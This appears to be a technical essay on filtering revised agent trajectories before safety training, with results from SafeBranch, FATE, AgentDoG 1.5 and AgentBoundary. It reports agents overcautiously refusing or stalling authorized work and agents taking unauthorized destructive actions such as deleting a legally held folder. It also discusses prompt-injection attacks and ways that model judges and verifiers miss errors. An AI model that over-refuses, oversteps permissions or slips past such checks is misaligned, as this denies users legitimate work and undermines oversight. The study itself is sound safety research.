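Yang and colleagues tested these models as agents, so applying their results to critics is an inference. If GPT-5.5 judged other agents' steps as cautiously as it acts, it would catch nearly all unauthorized actions but also flag many authorized ones that look dangerous. Its errors would recur on the same kinds of actions, such as deletions, payments and permission changes. The reviser would replace the flagged steps with questions and refusals, and the trained agent would learn the critic's over-refusal.

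GuardAgent, which writes a program to check an agent's tool calls, is closer to the critic's role. Yang and colleagues added it to four agents, and all four became safer on the routine-looking unauthorized tasks. But it also lowered two agents' completion of the risky-looking authorized tasks, from 28.7% to 18.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.5% to 26.8% for the small model Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Completion barely changed for Gemini 3.5 Flash and rose slightly for a large Qwen model. So a checker can be too cautious about another agent's actions, although the effect depends on the agent.

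This inference may not hold, because models can judge an action differently from how they would act themselves. GPT-4o, for example, set a baby's room to 0°C and then called the same action unsafe. A model that refuses to delete an approved folder might still recognize that the deletion was allowed when it reads another agent's run. A more permissive critic would not solve the problem by itself. The uncensored Qwen model completed 90.2% of the authorized tasks but acted unsafely in about a third of the unauthorized ones, so as a critic it might miss unsafe actions instead of wrongly flagging safe ones.

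## Checking the revisions before training

A reviser can repeat the original mistake, call a tool that doesn't exist, or avoid the harm only by giving up on the task. Checks for these errors range from a few lines of code to training an agent on the data and testing it. Running the simplest checks first leaves fewer revisions for the ones that take more work.

### Format and tool validity

A program can check that the tools in a revised step exist, and that their arguments have the right type and refer to real things. The data pipeline in *AgentDoG 1.5*, a May 2026 Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory report on guard models, includes checks of this kind. These checks would reject a call to archive "contracts-2042" on the team drive, because no folder there has that name.

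In *Beyond Task Completion: Training Capable and Safe Computer-Use Agents*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) filtered recorded runs of agents that operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Each step had to contain a written description and a matching tool call with valid arguments. Comparing the description with the call helps catch steps where the agent writes one thing and does another. The researchers also rejected runs in which the agent kept repeating an action or stopped only because of a timeout.

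A program should also compare the new step with the old one. In SafeBranch, the household-simulator method, 67 candidate repairs contained exactly the action they were meant to replace. A simple text comparison would have caught all of them, but the GPT-4o judge approved seven, which Lee and colleagues had to remove by hand.

None of this says anything about safety. The original deletion of contracts-2024 would pass every format check.

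### Running the step and applying safety rules

A valid tool call can still fail when the agent makes it. Lee and colleagues saw this when they had GPT-4o criticize an untrained agent's steps during its runs. In five runs, GPT-4o flagged a real hazard and proposed the right repair, wiping something clean, but the wipe failed because the agent hadn't wet the rag first. The software then executed the original unsafe action. A developer who only reads such a repair would probably accept it.

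Execution shows only whether a step works, so it needs to be combined with rules that detect harm. In 34 of the 46 unsafe runs that Lee and colleagues examined, the critique correctly included an action such as closing a cabinet before finishing, but the agent's new plan left it out. A rule that checks the final state catches this kind of revision, however good the critique was.

Some harms leave no trace in the final state. For example, an agent could share the contracts publicly, notice the mistake and make them private again. Kang and colleagues therefore check for hazards after every step. They built 914 tasks, each with a planted hazard such as a fake login page, and kept 460 runs in which the agent recognized the risk and still completed the task safely.

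The rules can be wrong too. Kang and colleagues test each task's grading program on known outcomes. One model writes the program, and a different model produces a correct result and several near misses. The program must give the untouched starting state zero, the correct result full marks, and every near miss less than full marks. In one spreadsheet task, the agent must enter a formula and display the answer to two decimal places, and a result that meets only one requirement scores 0.5.

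A developer could test a legal-hold rule in the same way. The rule should accept a drive where the contracts are archived and reject one where they have been permanently deleted or are in a trash folder that empties at midnight.

### The judge filter

A judge filter is a model that accepts or rejects each revision, and it can consider matters that no rule covers. In SafeBranch, GPT-4o accepts a new step only if it meets three conditions:

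1. **The agent had reason to take it.** The history before the step justifies the new action, without facts that only the critic's feedback supplied.
2. **It works and is useful.** The agent can execute it from the restored state, and it keeps the task moving.
3. **It resolves the violation.** The new action removes the hazard that triggered the revision.

The first condition would reject a revised step 3 that cites the legal hold. The second would reject a refusal when there is a safe way to continue. The third would reject a step that rereads the quota but keeps the planned deletion.

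The judge accepted 675 of 743 candidates, or 91%. It rejected a larger share on SafetyALFRED, the set of recorded household runs, where it turned down 139 of 506 pairs even though the new action in each one matched the benchmark's correct answer. The judge may have found other faults in those pairs or rejected good ones.

A judge that looks mainly at actions can also approve weak explanations. For example, training on Anthropic's filtered dilemmas did little to reduce misbehavior, even though the data contained good behavior.

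### Human review

To test the judge, Lee and colleagues had people review 100 pairs taken from different stages of filtering. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93 of them, and Cohen's kappa was 0.84. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.93, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater had accepted the same share of pairs but chosen them at random. The reported figures imply that p_e was about 0.56, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 56 pairs. The observed agreement was 84% of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

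With a sample of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 97% for accuracy and from roughly 0.73 to 0.95 for kappa. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because pairs from the same household task may resemble each other.

The paper doesn't report which way the seven disagreements went. If the judge rejected seven good pairs, the developer loses a little data, but if it accepted seven bad ones, it may have let through about a fifth of the bad pairs in the sample. This estimate is based on the kappa value, which suggests that roughly a third of the sample was unusable.

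The human reviewers applied the same three conditions as the GPT-4o judge. Their agreement with the judge shows that it applies those conditions much as people do, but both would miss a problem that the conditions don't cover.

Human raters don't always agree with each other either. When Yang and colleagues had several people rate the same agent runs for AgentBoundary, the raters' scores matched exactly 49.6% of the time for helpfulness and 91.5% of the time for the risk of the tool calls. Human review may therefore be more reliable for judging harm than usefulness, although raters can agree on risk more easily when most runs are clearly safe.

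### Which filter made the agent safer

Lee and colleagues also trained a separate agent on the pairs left after each filtering stage. Task success and safe success both rose sharply only at the last stage, so the judge filter alone brought no clear improvement.

It isn't certain what the last stage was. The main text and its figure describe it as the removal of near-duplicates. The appendix gives a different order:

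| Stage | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the runs | 753 |
| Near-duplicates merged | 743 |
| Accepted by the judge | 675 |
| Accepted by the paper's authors | 633 |

If the appendix is right, the jump followed the authors' review, which removed 42 pairs that the judge had accepted. Removing them is a more plausible cause of the jump than merging ten near-duplicates. The jump could also be chance, because each agent was trained only once and the test had 32 tasks. In the main experiment, safe success fell from 28.1% at one checkpoint to 16.1% at the next, so a jump between two agents is weak evidence about the data they trained on.

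### FATE

FATE, which Yin and colleagues released in May 2026, repairs whole trajectories and puts most of its effort into checking them. It works in rounds:

1. The agent attempts a set of development tasks. A verifier, usually a program that inspects the environment, scores each run from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal, and validity of the tool calls.
2. For each failed run, the same agent receives the task, the run and the scores with feedback. It writes eight corrected trajectories.
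3. The software resets the environment, executes each correction and scores it again. Where a benchmark can't execute trajectories, the method uses rule checks or diagnostic labels.
4. A filter removes corrections that score too low on usefulness, needless refusal or validity. For ordinary tasks, the minimums are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.70.
5. A second filter keeps the Pareto front. It removes any correction that another one matches on all four scores and beats on at least one.
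6. The agent trains on the selected corrections, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, which favors corrections that score above the average of their group.

The Pareto filter avoids deciding at the outset how much usefulness a gain in security is worth. To choose among the corrections that remain, FATE uses a weighted score,

r = Σ w_m z_m − λ max_m w_m(1 − z_m),

where z_m is the score on objective m, w_m is its weight, and λ sets the penalty for the largest weighted shortfall.

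Security has no minimum score, which matters for the drive run. Suppose one correction archives the contracts and scores 1 on everything except usefulness, where it gets 0.9. Another deletes them and scores 0 on security and 1 on the rest. Neither dominates the other, so both stay on the front. With FATE's weights for ordinary tasks, archiving gets 0.965 before the penalty and deleting gets 0.80, so archiving wins. But if all eight corrections deleted the folder, one of them could enter the training data. The validity check would often prevent this. In the paper's example, a run that tried to send a travel note to an attacker scored 0.40 on validity, below the minimum. To reject the deletion, though, the check would have to detect that the agent lacked permission.

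Yin and colleagues tested the trained agents on new tasks from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in tool results, and in AgentHarm, users make harmful requests. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after different kinds of training.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed | Harmful requests properly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
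| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| Failed runs, uncorrected | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| Corrections, not re-scored | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Corrections chosen for security only | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
| No score for needless refusal | 55.8% | 30.2% | 15.6% | 73.4% |
| No Pareto filter | 58.6% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 71.9% |
| No reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% | 75.0% |
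| Corrections from a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 73.4% |
| Full method | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

Training on corrections without re-scoring them produced about 70% of the full method's reduction in successful attacks and 74% of its reduction in obeyed harmful requests, but only 57% of its gain in completed tasks. Checking therefore seems to matter most for keeping the agent useful. Similarly, choosing corrections for security alone achieved nearly the full method's safety, but task completion was over ten points lower.

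The minimum scores also affect the balance between safety and task completion. Stricter minimums lowered attack success to 51.8% and task completion to 33.4%, while looser ones raised attack success to 58.6% and task completion to 42.1%.

The full method also helped with ordinary tasks. The task success rate without an attack rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, and needless refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. Four other models from different developers, each with at least 8 billion parameters, improved by similar amounts under attack.

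The 33.5% cut in attack success compares the trained agent with the untrained one, though the abstract presents it as a comparison with strong baselines. With the best rival defense, which filters the agent's tools, 55.2% of attacks succeeded, only slightly more than the 54.0% with FATE. FATE's advantage was in task completion, at 39.2% against 31.2%. Because more than half of the attacks still succeed, the agent isn't safe to use unsupervised with private data.

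The ablations are less reliable because the paper reports identical figures on all four measures for three different experiments: removing the re-scoring, fine-tuning on unfiltered corrections, and using a quarter of the usual verifier calls. The paper doesn't explain why the figures match.

The agent learns to write each correction in response to the repair prompt, which contains the failed run and the feedback, but it has neither when it is in use. SafeBranch's agent did much worse when the critic's feedback stayed in its training context. The repair prompt also asks for observations as part of the corrected trajectory, and the paper doesn't say whether real observations replace them before training.

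### Filtered and unfiltered safety data

*AgentDoG 1.5* compares filtered and unfiltered data on a larger scale. Its examples are synthetic runs in which an agent handles a planted risk safely, rather than repairs of an agent's own mistakes. The guard model checked whether the agent recognized the danger, avoided unsafe tool calls and, where possible, kept working on the harmless part of the task. It accepted 28,705 of 32,787 runs.

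The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on harmless tool-use data alone, or on the same data plus the safety runs before or after filtering.

| Measure | Untrained | Harmless data only | With unfiltered safety runs | With filtered safety runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 57.5% | 45.6% | 31.9% | 20.3% |
| Harmful requests refused | 28.4% | 27.8% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Successful attacks, AgentSecurityBench | 90.4% | 85.2% | 34.7% | 23.8% |
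| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 77.2% | 36.1% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDyn | 49.4% | 25.0% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Correct function calls | 76.0% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 81.1% |

Removing an eighth of the safety runs improved results on eight of the paper's twelve measures, made three slightly worse and left one unchanged. This is the clearest evidence here that filtering by a model can improve safety training, although there was no comparison with an agent trained after removing the same number of runs at random.

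The filter helped even though it makes many mistakes. On ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent runs, the 4-billion-parameter version caught 80% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe ones. It may do better on data like its own training examples.

The filter didn't protect the agent's usefulness. Adding safety runs to the harmless data reduced completion of ordinary AgentDyn tasks from 25.0% to 6.1%, with or without the filter. A filter that judges runs one at a time can't detect that a dataset as a whole teaches too much caution. Kang and colleagues found a related problem when they used extra refusals in place of demonstrations where the agent avoids a hazard and continues its task. The agent avoided about as many attacks as before (66.7% compared with 66.3%), but its success on ordinary desktop tasks fell from 49.7% to 43.2%, even though each of those refusals could have passed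 a careful review.

### AgentBoundary's rules for corrected reasoning

Yang and colleagues set six conditions for the examples that train their corrector, the model that rewrites an agent's reasoning before it acts:

1. Every action uses a tool the agent has, or ends the run.
2. The label fits the task. Steps in authorized tasks can't count as unsafe, and steps in unauthorized tasks can't count as over-cautious.
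3. Every faulty step has a stated reason and a corrected thought.
4. The recorded action and later observations follow from the original thought, not the corrected one.
5. A correction for over-caution resumes the authorized work instead of giving general safety advice. A correction for an unsafe step stops or redirects the harm and keeps any part that was safe.
6. The corrector's input contains no labels, reasons, corrected thoughts or expected outcomes.

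The fourth condition keeps a corrected thought from appearing to cause results it didn't produce. The fifth covers harm and, unlike many safety filters, excessive caution too.

The second condition would exclude the drive run, because the user's request is legitimate and the agent does harm while carrying it out. That condition works for AgentBoundary's matched tasks, but a developer who revises real accidents would have to drop it. The sixth condition keeps answers out of the input, but none of the conditions requires the corrected thought to be based only on what the agent knew. SafeBranch's first condition would add that requirement.

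To measure the effect of training, Yang and colleagues compared the trained corrector with an untrained version in the same role. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed among those that looked risky but were authorized, then the share handled safely among those that looked routine but were unauthorized.

| Agent | No corrector | Untrained corrector | Trained corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% / 99.5% | 46.7% / 87.6% | 57.8% / 99.5% |
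| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% / 91.2% | 56.4% / 89.7% | 58.9% / 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% / 87.2% | 38.9% / 88.6% | 55.6% / 97.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 38.5% / 83.5% | 41.9% / 83.9% | 50.8% / 94.1% |

The untrained corrector made GPT-5.5 more willing to act, including when it shouldn't. Training the corrector raised both scores for all four agents, which weren't retrained, by an average of about ten points for authorized work and nine for safety. The examples evidently taught the corrector something about permission. But no corrector was trained on data that broke the six conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the conditions contributed.

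### Why the checker should differ from the critic and reviser

A checker is more useful the more errors it catches that the critic and reviser missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 revisions are bad. A checker that misses 10% of the bad revisions leaves 10 in the data. If the checker tends to overlook the same errors as the reviser and misses half, it leaves 50, and its verdicts will look just as confident as those of the better checker.

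SafeBranch uses GPT-4o as both critic and judge, so the judge may miss the critic's errors. The simulator's rules reduce this risk, but they don't help with the judge's first condition. If GPT-4o gives advice that relies on a fact the agent didn't have, it may miss the problem again when it judges the result.

Judging the revisions with a model from another developer should help, but leading judge models make many of the same errors. Programmed checks are more independent because they examine the environment instead of the text. The judge can also be shown only the history and the new step, so that it can't mistake the critic's information for the agent's. A separate call can then use the full record to decide whether the revision would have prevented the harm.

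The final test should also use different checks from the filter. In FATE, the same kinds of verifiers produce the feedback, select the corrections and grade the trained agent. The test tasks are new, but a harm that the verifiers can't detect would be missed at all three stages. *AgentDoG 1.5* partly avoids this problem by testing its agents on benchmarks that other researchers built.

### The three replacements for step 3

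These checks would treat the three possible replacements for the deletion of contracts-2024 quite differently.

| Check | Refuse | Ask Dana | Inspect the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and tools | Passes | Passes if the agent can message Dana and wait | Passes if a tool can read the retention settings |
| Execution | The drive stays 96% full | Needs a person or model to answer as Dana | Shows what the drive really returns |
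| Legal-hold rule | Passes | Passes at this step | Passes at this step |
| Judge filter | Fails, because it abandons the task | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Human review | Fails | Fails if the reviewer knows that Dana can't approve deletions | Passes if the settings show legal holds |

The legal-hold rule can't distinguish between the three because none of them deletes anything. Continuing the run would be more informative, because the rule would catch a later deletion whether the agent relied on Dana's approval or on empty retention settings.

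The judge would probably accept the question to Dana, since asking seems cautious and keeps the task open. To reject it, the judge would need a constitution that states who can approve a deletion.

Inspection is the best candidate for training if trying it on the test drive reveals the hold. The trained agent should then be tested on two more drives, one with a different protected folder and one with temporary files that the user has approved for deletion. It should leave the protected folder alone and delete the temporary files without asking again.
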